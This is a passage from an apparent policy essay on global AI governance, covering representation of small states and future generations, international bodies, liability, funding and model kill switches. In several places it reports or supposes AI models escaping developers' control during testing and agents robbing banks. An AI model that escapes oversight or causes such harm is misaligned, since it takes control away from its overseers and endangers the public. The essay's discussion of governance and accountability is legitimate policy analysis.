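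The principle does not specify how to count votes. If every living person had one vote, Barbadians would hold about 0.0035% of the total. In the General Assembly, where each state has one vote, Barbados holds about 0.5%, the same as India, so a Barbadian counts for roughly 5,000 times as much as an Indian. Counting people seems fairer for decisions about extinction risk, since everyone has a life to lose, but counting states gives small islands some protection against being outvoted.

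A narrower principle gives a say only to people who must obey the decision. Barbadians do not have to obey OpenAI or American law, so on this view they have no claim to vote on either, however much danger they are in. But they can claim a part in writing any international standard their own government must apply, which was Wagner's point. The principle would also give a say to people living under an AI system that nobody could remove from power, but they would get that say too late to use it.

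The third ground is expertise. We do not hold referendums on reactor design, and a badly informed majority could allow a dangerous model or ban a harmless one. But knowing more about a risk does not by itself give anyone the right to impose it. As the philosopher David Estlund puts it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Many of the people who know most about frontier models also work for the companies that sell them, and the rest are concentrated in a few countries. The UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill has estimated that researchers and developers in all of Africa have fewer than 1,000 graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs (Mills 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*).

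Estimating how likely a model is to cause a disaster requires experts, but they have no special knowledge of how much danger a fisherman in Barbados ought to accept. It would make sense to let experts estimate the risk and let the people exposed to it set the limit, provided those people can get advice from experts who take no money from AI companies.

### What exists at the end of 2026

Six recent bodies and initiatives give more countries some part in these decisions. None of them can stop a company from training or releasing a model.

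| | Who takes part | What it does | Part played by the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, serving as individuals | Assesses the evidence | Governments do not join |
| Global Dialogue | Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners | Holds discussions | Open to both |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatory countries | Promotes development and shares technology | China leads it |
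| Norwegian and Finnish call | 32 states and the European Commission | Asks for testing and a new institution | Neither was a first signatory |
| Paris call | 18 leaders and 11 AI developers | Records voluntary promises | Neither had signed by the day after its launch |
| Bridgetown summit | More than 250 delegates | Issued a call to action | An American diplomat and Chinese experts were due to attend |

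The UN panel began a three-year term in February 2026. It can publish reports, but it cannot inspect a laboratory or demand a company's test results. It is still useful to a government without its own experts. Guterres told the Security Council that the panel gives every country the same evidence to work from (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

Every UN member can take part in the Global Dialogue. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired its two-day first session, and the next will be in New York in May 2027. Guterres said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica (2026). He can hardly have meant this literally, since the General Assembly had adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, but the Dialogue clearly brought in many newcomers. The Advisory Body had wanted two meetings a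 year, at which states could also volunteer information about serious AI incidents. The current schedule leaves a long wait of ten months after an incident like OpenAI's in July.

A delegation also gains less from taking part in international talks if it cannot judge what it hears. In *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, an account by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), the Indian researcher Urvashi Aneja calls the lack of oversight capacity one of the least discussed divides in AI. Linda Bonyo, who runs a digital law organisation in Nairobi, complains that too many of the talks are in Geneva, which is expensive for African campaigners to reach.

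China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026. Mills reports that most of its 29 signatories are low- and middle-income countries, and that it puts more weight on development and technology transfer than on safety and rights. It presents itself as an answer to the exclusion of the 118 countries. Even if all its signatories came from those 118, 89 would still be outside. Members may find it easier to get Chinese technology, but a member harmed by a Chinese model would have to complain to an organisation led by China. A body led by the United States would have the same weakness.

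In September 2026, the prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. It asks companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. It also asks UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. This is the most ambitious of the six proposals, but a request to explore the idea doesn't commit anyone to anything. The leaders of Kenya and South Africa were among the first to sign, so it was not only a European project, and 32 states had joined by late November, according to Global Issues.

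The Paris call of 9 November is the only one of the six that AI companies signed alongside governments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed it. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting down models, including during training and internal use. The commitment covers only operations "within their control", so it would not help once a model was running on someone else's computers. Signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which could help countries that cannot run their own tests.

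Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed the Paris Call by the following day, although the US treasury secretary joined the discussion. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports a French safety group's complaint that the call lacks enforcement, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Each signatory can therefore keep its promises while deciding for itself how much risk is acceptable.

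In Bridgetown two weeks later, Guterres proposed a multilateral AI risk management framework, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. He wants states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade them. Gill had earlier described the framework as something countries could use to build their own safety systems, and said, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation".

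The summit's call to action mainly asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Mottley argued at the summit that a country unable to understand and regulate AI cannot protect its people, as Xinhua reported in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026). She is right about AI that Barbados buys, but even a skilled Barbadian regulator could do little about a model that a company is still testing in California.

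Someone who objects to AI risk as a form of domination would find this disappointing, because Barbadians can now hear the evidence and state their case but have no more control over the companies than before.

### Institutions for people who cannot vote yet

People born in 2126 have no seat in Geneva or Bridgetown, though governments have often promised to consider them. Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler found in 2021 that 81 of 196 national constitutions mentioned future generations, but only about 32 imposed a duty towards them.

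In September 2024 the UN's members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as part of the Pact for the Future. The Declaration defines future generations as people who do not yet exist and will inherit the planet, and it commits governments to take their needs and interests into account. The United States and China both accepted it. But it is not a treaty, and nobody can take a government to court for ignoring it. The Declaration notes a proposal for a special UN envoy for future generations but does not create the post.

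The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations (2023) make much stronger demands, but about 60 lawyers and human rights experts, not governments, wrote them. Under the Principles, giving a harm less weight just because it falls on a later generation is discrimination, which would rule out the δ term in the economists' discounting formula. The Principles also say that states violate future people's rights if they fail to prohibit research that poses a foreseeable and substantial risk to those rights. A court that accepted this could order a government to stop some AI development. The Principles state that nobody has a right to be born, so they have the same difficulty with extinction as the rights view.

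Wales has gone further than most countries in putting such ideas into law. An act of 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and created a commissioner to speak for future generations. The commissioner can investigate a public body and make recommendations, which the body must follow unless it has a good reason not to. She cannot block a decision. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a motorway around Newport that the commissioner had opposed. The first minister cited its cost and environmental damage, so he might have cancelled it without her opposition. The same year, a legal challenge to a school closure relied partly on the act, but a judge refused to hear it because the act's duties were too general.

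Hungary gave its ombudsman stronger powers. From 2008 he could investigate complaints, demand documents from companies, ask authorities to suspend permits and take part in court cases. In 2012 a new government merged his office into the general human rights ombudsman's, leaving a deputy with a smaller staff and less independence. The post still has some influence. In 2018 the deputy supported a successful Constitutional Court challenge to a law that would have let people drill wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit.

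Israel had a similar experience. In 2001 its parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations, who could delay bills by asking for time to comment on them. When his term ended in 2006, parliament did not replace him. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but politicians have a reason to get rid of an office that can delay their bills, and future people cannot vote them out for doing so.

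Courts are harder to abolish. In 1990 a group of children in the Philippines, represented by their parents and the lawyer Antonio Oposa, sued the government to cancel its logging licences. They sued on behalf of themselves and generations not yet born. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993) the Supreme Court ruled that they could, because each generation has a responsibility to preserve nature for the next.

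The famous judgment cancelled no licences. The Supreme Court sent the case back to a lower court, where the children's side did not pursue it, and the government had already banned logging in old-growth forests. The lasting change was to the country's court rules, which since 2010 have allowed any Filipino to bring an environmental case on behalf of generations yet unborn.

Young people have won more by suing for themselves. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court found that the country's climate law left too much of the cut in emissions until after 2030, when the claimants would have to live with drastic restrictions. Parliament then raised the 2030 target for emissions cuts from 55% to 65%. The court did not find that Germany had violated the rights of the claimants who lived in Bangladesh and Nepal. A German child could use the same reasoning to challenge a reckless AI policy, though a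 similar challenge by a child from Barbados would probably fail.

### Whether anyone can speak for the unborn

An elected politician represents voters because they chose her and can remove her. Future people can do neither, so critics say that a commissioner who claims to represent them is only giving her own opinion. But a baby cannot choose or remove a court-appointed guardian either, and the guardian can still speak for the baby because some of the baby's interests are obvious.

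Some interests of people in 2126 are obvious too, such as meeting their basic needs and not living under rulers they can never remove. But these interests do not settle every question about AI. One guardian might ask for slower development because of the danger of permanent tyranny, while another might ask for faster development because it could cure diseases that would otherwise still kill people in 2126. Both could be sincere, and nobody could ask the people they represent which guardian was right.

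The American political theorist Dennis Thompson suggests a more limited role in a 2010 paper on representing future generations. He argues that we should act as trustees of the democratic process, so that later citizens can make their own decisions. Such a trustee would oppose handing the police and the courts to AI agents that nobody could replace, but would have no special authority over how fast the economy should grow. The role would also cover preventing extinction, since later citizens must exist to make decisions.

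Even a limited role could be abused. In 2013 an American navy ship ran aground on a protected reef in the Philippines, and a group of Filipinos sued, partly on behalf of the unborn. In *Arigo v. Swift* (2014), the Philippine Supreme Court held that state immunity protected the American officers. One of the judges, Marvic Leonen, also argued against the *Oposa* rule. He warned that people who sue in the name of the unborn may shut out the arguments of others, and that future generations could be bound by a case they had no chance to argue.

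The temptation to claim to speak for future people is greater with AI because the stakes and the numbers are so large. If future people had votes in proportion to Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate of 100 trillion, everyone now alive would have less than 0.01% of the total, and whoever voted on behalf of future people could outvote all of them. A billionaire, a president or the head of an AI company could claim to know what future people want, and use that claim to override people in Chad who want electricity this year.

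A guardian should therefore not get votes according to the number of possible future people. It would be safer to give her the power to ask questions, publish objections and delay a decision for a fixed time, while elected representatives keep the final say. She should have no financial interest in AI. People from countries that don't build AI should help choose her, because a guardian chosen only by Americans might notice a threat to Americans in 2126 but overlook one to Barbadians.

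Ordinary people could help represent future generations. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, researchers asked some residents to imagine themselves as citizens of 2060 and negotiate the town's future with residents who spoke for the present. Those speaking for 2060 tended to favour more ambitious long-term plans, even when these were harder to carry out. The experiment was small and concerned local policy, and participants' ideas of 2060 may have mostly reflected present concerns. But it suggests that a panel of citizens chosen by lot could take later generations seriously, so the task need not be left to philosophers or rich donors.

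### Which designs could bind AI developers

Only governments with power over a company can force it to change its plans. The American and Chinese governments have the most power, because they can stop a model during training, before anyone has sold it. They could also give foreigners a say. Under the Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty on environmental damage across borders, a government must notify neighbouring countries about projects that could seriously harm them, such as large power stations, and let their citizens comment before it decides. A similar rule for frontier models would require the United States to publish a risk assessment and answer objections from a country such as Barbados, but would not give that country a veto. Both the American and Chinese governments would first have to agree to the rule. The United States has not ratified the Espoo Convention, and China is not a party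 to it.

Other countries can set conditions for access to their markets. According to allAfrica, Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to agree to the Paris principles before selling their products. That would put pressure on Google and Meta even if the American government stayed out. The European Union already does something similar with its AI Act, which lets it fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Barbados is too small to do this alone, but Caribbean or African countries acting together would be harder for companies to ignore.

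Conditions on sales don't cover dangers that arise before a sale, as when OpenAI's models escaped during testing in July. To cover such cases, a government would have to make access to its market depend on how a company trains and tests all its models, including those it never sells, and would need some way to check that the company complies.

The Netherlands has another kind of leverage because ASML is based there. Its prime minister signed the Paris call and the Norwegian-Finnish call. If the Dutch government allowed exports of ASML's chip-printing machines only to places with credible safety rules, it could slow dangerous AI development in a way the other signatories could not. But it would risk retaliation from much larger countries, and existing chips would keep working. Taiwan has similar leverage through TSMC but no seat at the UN.

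An international institution of the kind Norway and Finland want could combine these powers. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes one design. An international body would certify that a country's AI rules meet a common standard. Members would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries or to sell them the chips and equipment needed to make such products. Each government would still regulate its own companies, so a small country would not have to inspect AI companies abroad. The small country would instead help write the standard and decide which countries met it.

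The design could work only if its members controlled enough customers and chip supplies to make exclusion costly. The United States and China may see no reason to let others certify them. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, depends on the Security Council to punish serious violations, and the United States and China each have a veto there.

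A certification body would also be the best place for a guardian of future people. An adviser to the UN could be ignored, and a commissioner in one country could speak with authority only about that country's companies. A guardian inside the body could require a delay of, say, six months before members approved rules that let companies train a much more capable class of model. A delay can lead to deaths if it holds up a useful medicine, so it should have a time limit. But members could lift a mistaken delay, whereas they might never be able to recall a model that had spread to computers around the world.

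## Who should pay and who should answer for harm

An international body that checked countries' AI rules would need funding, and people harmed if its checks failed would need compensation. The same countries need not pay for both. Portugal, for example, could reasonably help pay for testing models it did not build but object to paying for damage that an American company had caused.

### Dividing a $3 billion bill

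Philosophers who write on climate change have proposed three principles for sharing costs: those who create a risk should pay, those who benefit should, or those who can afford it should. In *Global Environment and International Inequality* (1999), the American philosopher Henry Shue argued that rich industrial countries should pay on the basis of both contribution and ability to pay. These two principles overlap less for AI, because most rich countries build little of it.

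The table shows four ways governments could divide a hypothetical $3 billion bill for AI safety. Computing power and notable models roughly measure who creates the risk, while national income roughly measures who can afford to pay.

| Basis for sharing $3 billion | United States | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading computing power, 2025 | $2.25 billion | $0.45 billion | $0.30 billion |
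| Notable AI models, 2025 | $1.65 billion | $0.98 billion | $0.36 billion |
| National income at market exchange rates | about $0.8 billion | about $0.5 billion | about $1.7 billion |
| National income adjusted for local prices | about $0.45 billion | about $0.6 billion | about $1.95 billion |

The United States would pay almost three times as much if governments set contributions by computing power rather than by income at market exchange rates. China's bill would more than double if they counted models instead of chips. Portugal would owe about $8 million and Barbados about $200,000 if contributions were based on income.

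Those who create a risk could have avoided it by acting differently, which is a good reason to make them pay for it. People usually make an exception for those who could not have known about the danger, which is partly why climate negotiators still argue about nineteenth-century emissions. AI developers cannot plead ignorance. In September 2026, Sam Altman told the United Nations, "We could lose control of the future to AI," and Dario Amodei said that badly managed AI could endanger humanity as a whole, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

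Computing power is a poor measure of danger. A careful laboratory with a million chips may create less risk than a reckless one with 100,000, and a charge per chip would give neither a reason to take more care. Car insurers charge bad drivers more, but nobody can yet rate how risky AI laboratories are as reliably.

If those who benefit should pay, it makes more sense to charge people for what they gain from AI itself than for protection against AI disasters. Everyone benefits from that protection, but charging Barbadians for it would be like charging a pedestrian for a driver's brakes. Those who gain from AI include American shareholders and users in many countries, but nobody has measured their gains well enough to add a row to the table. Danish (2026), in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, wants the UN panel to work out who captures AI's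 economic value, who bears the costs and how much companies gain from developing countries' data. Danish works for the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries.

Under the ability-to-pay principle, countries that can afford to pay for harm should do so even if they didn't cause it, just as a bystander who can swim should save a drowning child whom someone else pushed in. But if governments relied on this principle alone, AI companies could take risks and leave any country with money to pay for the harm. Charging every country the same percentage of its income would also be unfair to the poorest, since losing 1% of income may mean less food for a Chadian but usually doesn't for an American.

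Who should pay depends on what the money is for. The countries whose companies take the risk should pay for testing frontier models, because testing is part of the cost of building them. The cost of hospitals and cyber response teams in poor countries is better divided according to ability to pay, because those countries would need them even if nobody built another frontier model.

### Where AI differs from climate change

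Climate law follows the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. All states share a duty, but each state's part depends on how much it contributed to the problem and how much it can afford to pay. The United States put on record that it did not accept any liability under the principle.

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions limits for a fixed list of developed countries. China was not on the list, and within about a decade it was emitting more carbon dioxide than the United States. A list of leading AI developers could go out of date much faster, so governments would need to revise it every year or two.

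As with climate change, people who gain little from AI may suffer a great deal from it, and later generations have no say. Wendy Hall, a member of the UN's AI Advisory Body, warned in 2024 that without a global AI fund the world might repeat its mistakes on climate change, according to *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech*.

Greenhouse gases build up over decades and each tonne adds a little, so a rich country can make up for a poor one's emissions by cutting its own. An AI catastrophe, however, could come all at once from a single model, and care taken at other laboratories could not make up for it. A poor country that hosts frontier training should therefore meet the same safety standard as the United States. So should China, although a climate agreement might treat it more leniently because of its lower income per person. Countries can still differ in how much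 they pay for inspections and how much help they receive.

Few actors cause the danger, so there is also less reason than with climate change to spread the duty to cut back across many countries. Chad, for example, has some greenhouse gas emissions to reduce but no frontier AI laboratory to restrain. Slower harms, such as lost skills, are more like climate change because many companies and millions of users contribute to them.

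### The duty to prevent harm across borders

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may let people use its territory to cause serious damage of this kind in another country, and it held Canada responsible for the company's fumes.

The duty also covers dangers other than pollution. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that had killed British sailors, because Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned anyone. By the same reasoning, a government that knew an AI agent had escaped from a laboratory on its territory should warn the countries in danger. Xinhua reported that Guterres called in Bridgetown for more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

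In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave its opinion on what states must do about climate change. Law students from Pacific islands had started the campaign for the opinion, and Vanuatu took it to the UN General Assembly. The judges held unanimously that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, under customary law as well as treaties. A state must do what it reasonably can, including regulating private companies, but it does not have to guarantee that no harm will occur. States with greater means and better information about the risk must do more.

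A state that breaks this duty may have to pay compensation, even if many others contributed to the harm. The country claiming compensation must show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the wrongful act and its losses. The judges also said that governments should consider future generations when they set climate policy, but this does not let anyone claim damages on behalf of people born in 2126.

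The opinion is not binding, and because it concerned the climate, lawyers can apply it to AI only by analogy. The analogy would fit a government that knew a company's model could attack foreign water systems and did nothing to restrain the company. Causation might even be easier to prove than in a climate case, since one agent may have attacked one bank. Getting the case heard would be harder, because neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general jurisdiction, and Barbados could usually sue them there only if they agreed. Even after a favourable judgment, payment can take a long time, and Albania did not settle with Britain until the 1990s.

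### Paying without proof of fault

If the United States regulated its AI laboratories as carefully as it reasonably could and an AI agent still robbed a Barbadian bank, Barbados would have no claim under the duty to prevent harm. In space law, by contrast, the 1972 Liability Convention requires a state that launches an object into space to pay for any damage the object does on the ground, whether or not anyone was careless, and even if a private company carried out the launch. The United States and China are both parties to the convention.

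In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a huge area. Nobody died, but the search and clean-up cost about 14 million Canadian dollars. Canada claimed about six million of that, and the Soviet Union paid three million in 1981 without admitting liability.

Canada's claim against a superpower produced some money within about three years. But Canada recovered less than a quarter of its costs, even though it was rich and had powerful allies. A Caribbean state might have had to accept even less.

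The case for liability without fault is much the same for AI as for satellites. People on the ground gain little from a particular satellite launch and cannot protect themselves from it. An AI treaty on this model would require the American government to pay the Barbadian bank and then recover the money from the company. The government would then have a financial reason to regulate its AI companies well.

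An AI agent is harder to trace than a satellite, though. States register what they launch, whereas an agent may run on rented computers in a third country under a false name. Developers would have to keep records that let investigators trace it. Governments would also have to decide who pays when a criminal misuses a model, or when somebody removes the safeguards from a model that anyone can download. They could start with agents that escape a developer's own control, because no outsider shares the blame in those cases.

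### Harm that nobody can compensate

Suppose a decision would earn an AI company $50 billion but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. If each life is worth $7 million, the low American figure that Shulman and Thornley used, the expected loss is $560 trillion. Yet the company should expect to pay no compensation for extinction, because nobody would be left to claim it. Liability therefore cannot deter a company from risking extinction or repair the loss.

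Liability also works badly for catastrophes that humanity would survive. If each death is valued at $7 million, a million deaths come to $7 trillion, probably more than any AI developer could pay. A company cannot lose more than it has, so liability for a disaster ten times as large would not deter it any further.

Insurance helps with smaller accidents. American nuclear operators must buy private cover and contribute to a shared pool, which together would provide roughly $16 billion after an accident. An insurer that had to pay for losses at hacked banks might insist on independent tests before covering an AI laboratory, and some of those tests would also make a larger disaster less likely. But an insurer has no financial reason to worry about extinction, since it would never have to pay.

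The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts add damages when a smaller accident could have become an uninsurable disaster. Suppose an AI failure cost a bank $100 million and had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage instead. The court would add $100 million, the expected cost of the disaster that did not happen. The company would then have a reason to prevent large disasters, including any that would leave no one to sue it. But a court would have to estimate the odds, and a dangerous model might not cause a smaller accident first.

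The remaining option is to set limits that apply before anyone builds or runs a dangerous model. Xinhua reported that Guterres told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy earned trust because governments held their makers to account. Companies in all three fields also need approval before they start. Stop the Race to Replace Humans' campaign declaration, *Say No To Reckless AI*, proposes a stricter rule for AI. It would prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it can be safe. The declaration doesn't define "strong" or "broad", or specify whether the public includes people in countries such as Barbados.

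If humanity survived a disaster in 2126, compensation could still help the victims. The company responsible might have closed long before then, so governments could make developers pay into a fund now. If $1 billion grew by 2% a year after inflation, it would be worth about $7.2 billion after a century. The fund would need strong legal protection, because politicians who abolish a commissioner for future generations could also spend the money set aside for them.

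### Proposals for AI

The table gives a brief assessment of six proposals by what they would do for poorer countries now and for future people.

| Proposal | Poorer countries now | Future people |
|---|---|---|
| Global Fund | Training and basic equipment | Some protection, if it pays for people who test models |
| Regional computing power | Cheaper access to chips | Some protection, if testers can use the chips |
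| Tax on AI use | Little money where few people pay for AI | Little, unless governments save it or spend it on safety |
| Windfall sharing | Nothing until profits are enormous | Possibly a lasting fund |
| Liability | Compensation for limited damage | More care by developers, but not about extinction |
| Right to cut off a model | Protection from a faulty purchase | Less dependence on systems that nobody can replace |

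### The Global Fund and shared computers

Guterres described a possible Global Fund in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). With an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, the fund would give the countries furthest behind some computing power, data, models, trained people and a national strategy within two to four years. If it divided $3 billion equally among the 92 states the UN classes as vulnerable, each would get about $33 million. That could pay for a small team of experts in Barbados but would cover little of what Ethiopia needs.

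In February 2026 Guterres set a target of $3 billion for a Global AI Fund, an amount he called less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). In July he was still promising recommendations (Eastleigh Voice, *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*), and in November the fund was still a proposal. Private donors can move faster, and in September the Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion to improve access to AI (AsiaOne, *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality*, 2026). But the foundation is accountable to its trustees, not to the countries it helps.

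Contributions to the UN fund would be voluntary, so donors could stop at any time. One option is for technology platforms to donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would require between $6 trillion and $30 trillion in transactions. Guterres cites a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But France, which led the scheme, made the charge compulsory, so it is better evidence for a tax than for donations.

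Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024) argue in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* that closing the gap in AI is a duty of international cooperation, not charity. They rely on the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which China has ratified but the United States has only signed. The United States would be the largest payer under most ways of dividing the bill. Trump told the General Assembly in September that he "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He was talking about control, not money, but he is unlikely to agree to a compulsory payment.

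Guterres also suggests AI development bonds. Donor governments would make legally binding pledges to pay over many years, and investors would provide the money immediately in return for those payments. Similar bonds nearly doubled the funding of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, in their first five years. Binding pledges would make the money harder to withdraw, but future taxpayers would have to repay it. They may gain much less from AI chips that are obsolete after five years than from a vaccination programme that stops a disease from spreading, so bonds are a better way to pay for buildings and training than for chips.

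Participants at Bridgetown proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropists set up shared regional pools of graphics processors. At an illustrative $30,000 each, 10,000 processors would cost $300 million, excluding buildings and electricity. Gill estimates that researchers and developers in all of Africa have less than a tenth that many. The countries sharing the processors would have to decide who uses them first. If they reserved some time for safety tests in local languages, the pool could protect patients now and help find dangerous flaws before they spread.

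### Taxes on AI use and shares of AI profits

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) calls for research on a tax that governments would add to the price of AI use. At a 10% rate, a customer with a $20 bill would pay $2 in tax. The country where the customer uses the model would get the money, even if the model ran on computers in Virginia. Cloud companies would check how many tokens developers had sold, because developers could otherwise underreport their sales.

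A token tax would raise little at first for the poorest countries. If Kenyans spent $50 million a year on AI subscriptions, a 10% tax would raise at most $5 million, and users of free versions would add nothing. Developers might also pass the tax on to Kenyan customers. Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that businesses buy to produce something else, to avoid discouraging investment. But a company that replaced its clerks with AI might then pay no token tax, even though lost taxes on wages are one of the main reasons for the proposal.

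One objection is that countries with powerful AI industries could block the tax. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies after Trump broke off trade talks over it, and Kenya would be in a weaker position than Canada. The tax is also not a safety measure, because a homework helper in Nairobi would pay it while a laboratory testing a dangerous model on its own computers would not.

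Under windfall sharing, companies promise part of any extraordinary future profits before they know whether they will earn them. Suppose a company promised 1% of its yearly profit above $120 billion, which is about 0.1% of world output. If it earned $500 billion in a year, it would owe $3.8 billion, more than the UN's target for its fund but less than 50 cents for each person alive. Companies may be willing to sign because the promise costs little today, but they may look for a way out later.

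Signatories of The AI Pledge for Humanity see such payments as a debt. They hold that AI depends on everyone's writing, art and publicly funded research, so its gains should fund an income for all. That argument also covers people in Chad, though those who wrote little online may have contributed less to the training data than an American blogger. A simpler reason to include them is that those who can afford to pay should do so. The New Delhi declaration also endorsed the general idea, but its initiatives were voluntary, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026).

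Future people would gain most if companies paid into a permanent fund and governments spent only the returns. But a government that expected a large share of AI profits might oppose safety rules that delayed those profits.

### Suing developers and cutting off models

A Barbadian court could order an American laboratory to compensate a hacked bank, but if the laboratory had no property in Barbados, the bank would need American courts to enforce the order. New America's *Unlocking a Just AI Transition* (2023) proposes an international body that could hear such claims. Until one exists, national laws protect mainly people in large markets. From 9 December 2026, European Union countries must apply a revised product liability law that lets people claim for defective software, including AI, without proving that the maker was careless. The law covers only individuals, so even a European bank could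 not use it.

Mottley's kill switch would be easier to arrange, since a buyer can put it in a contract. The US government has taken a step towards this. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes a purchasing clause, in force since October, that gives American agencies notice of model changes, access to the replacement model and the right to run their own tests. Zava recommends that private buyers copy the clause's structure but warns that they lack the government's bargaining power. Barbados has even less, though it could negotiate jointly with its Caribbean neighbours.

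The switch would also need clear rules. American lawmakers want the power to order dangerous AI tools shut down quickly, according to Nationnews' *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that it is unclear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. An American order could stop a model on the developer's own computers, which would protect people in other countries too, whereas a Barbadian order could stop only its use in Barbados.

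A government may also hesitate to use the switch if hospitals and banks depend on the model. In England, about half of National Health Service trusts have AI tools that help radiologists read chest X-rays, and 86% of British financial firms report using AI, according to Claudia Koon Ghee Wee (2026) in *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?*. She is concerned that a supplier might go bankrupt, but turning off a model would cause the same problem. A right to cut off a model is therefore of little use without a second supplier or staff who can do the work. Keeping those alternatives would also let later generations take back tasks that people today hand over to AI.

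### When sharing AI spreads the danger

Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974. AI shared for peaceful purposes could also be misused. In the United Nations' *Science, technology and innovation in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), Guterres recommends wider access to AI for developing countries, but notes that AI may make biological hazards easier to create.

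The danger depends partly on how a company shares a model. When a model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can watch for misuse, fix flaws and block users. People who download a model can remove its safeguards, and nobody can take it back. Poorer countries have good reason to want models they can download, because a foreign company or government can't cut off their access. But a pandemic that someone caused with the help of a downloaded model would probably kill many people in those countries.

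Most of what poorer countries need does not require taking this risk. Developers could release smaller models for translation, farming and medical advice once independent testers found that these models added little to what an attacker could already do. If a model could help someone design a disease, its developer could share the vaccines the model helped to create, or let approved scientists use the model at a regional centre that kept records. Poorer countries should help to decide which models need these limits, because American and Chinese companies could otherwise call a model too dangerous to share when they wanted to keep it for themselves.
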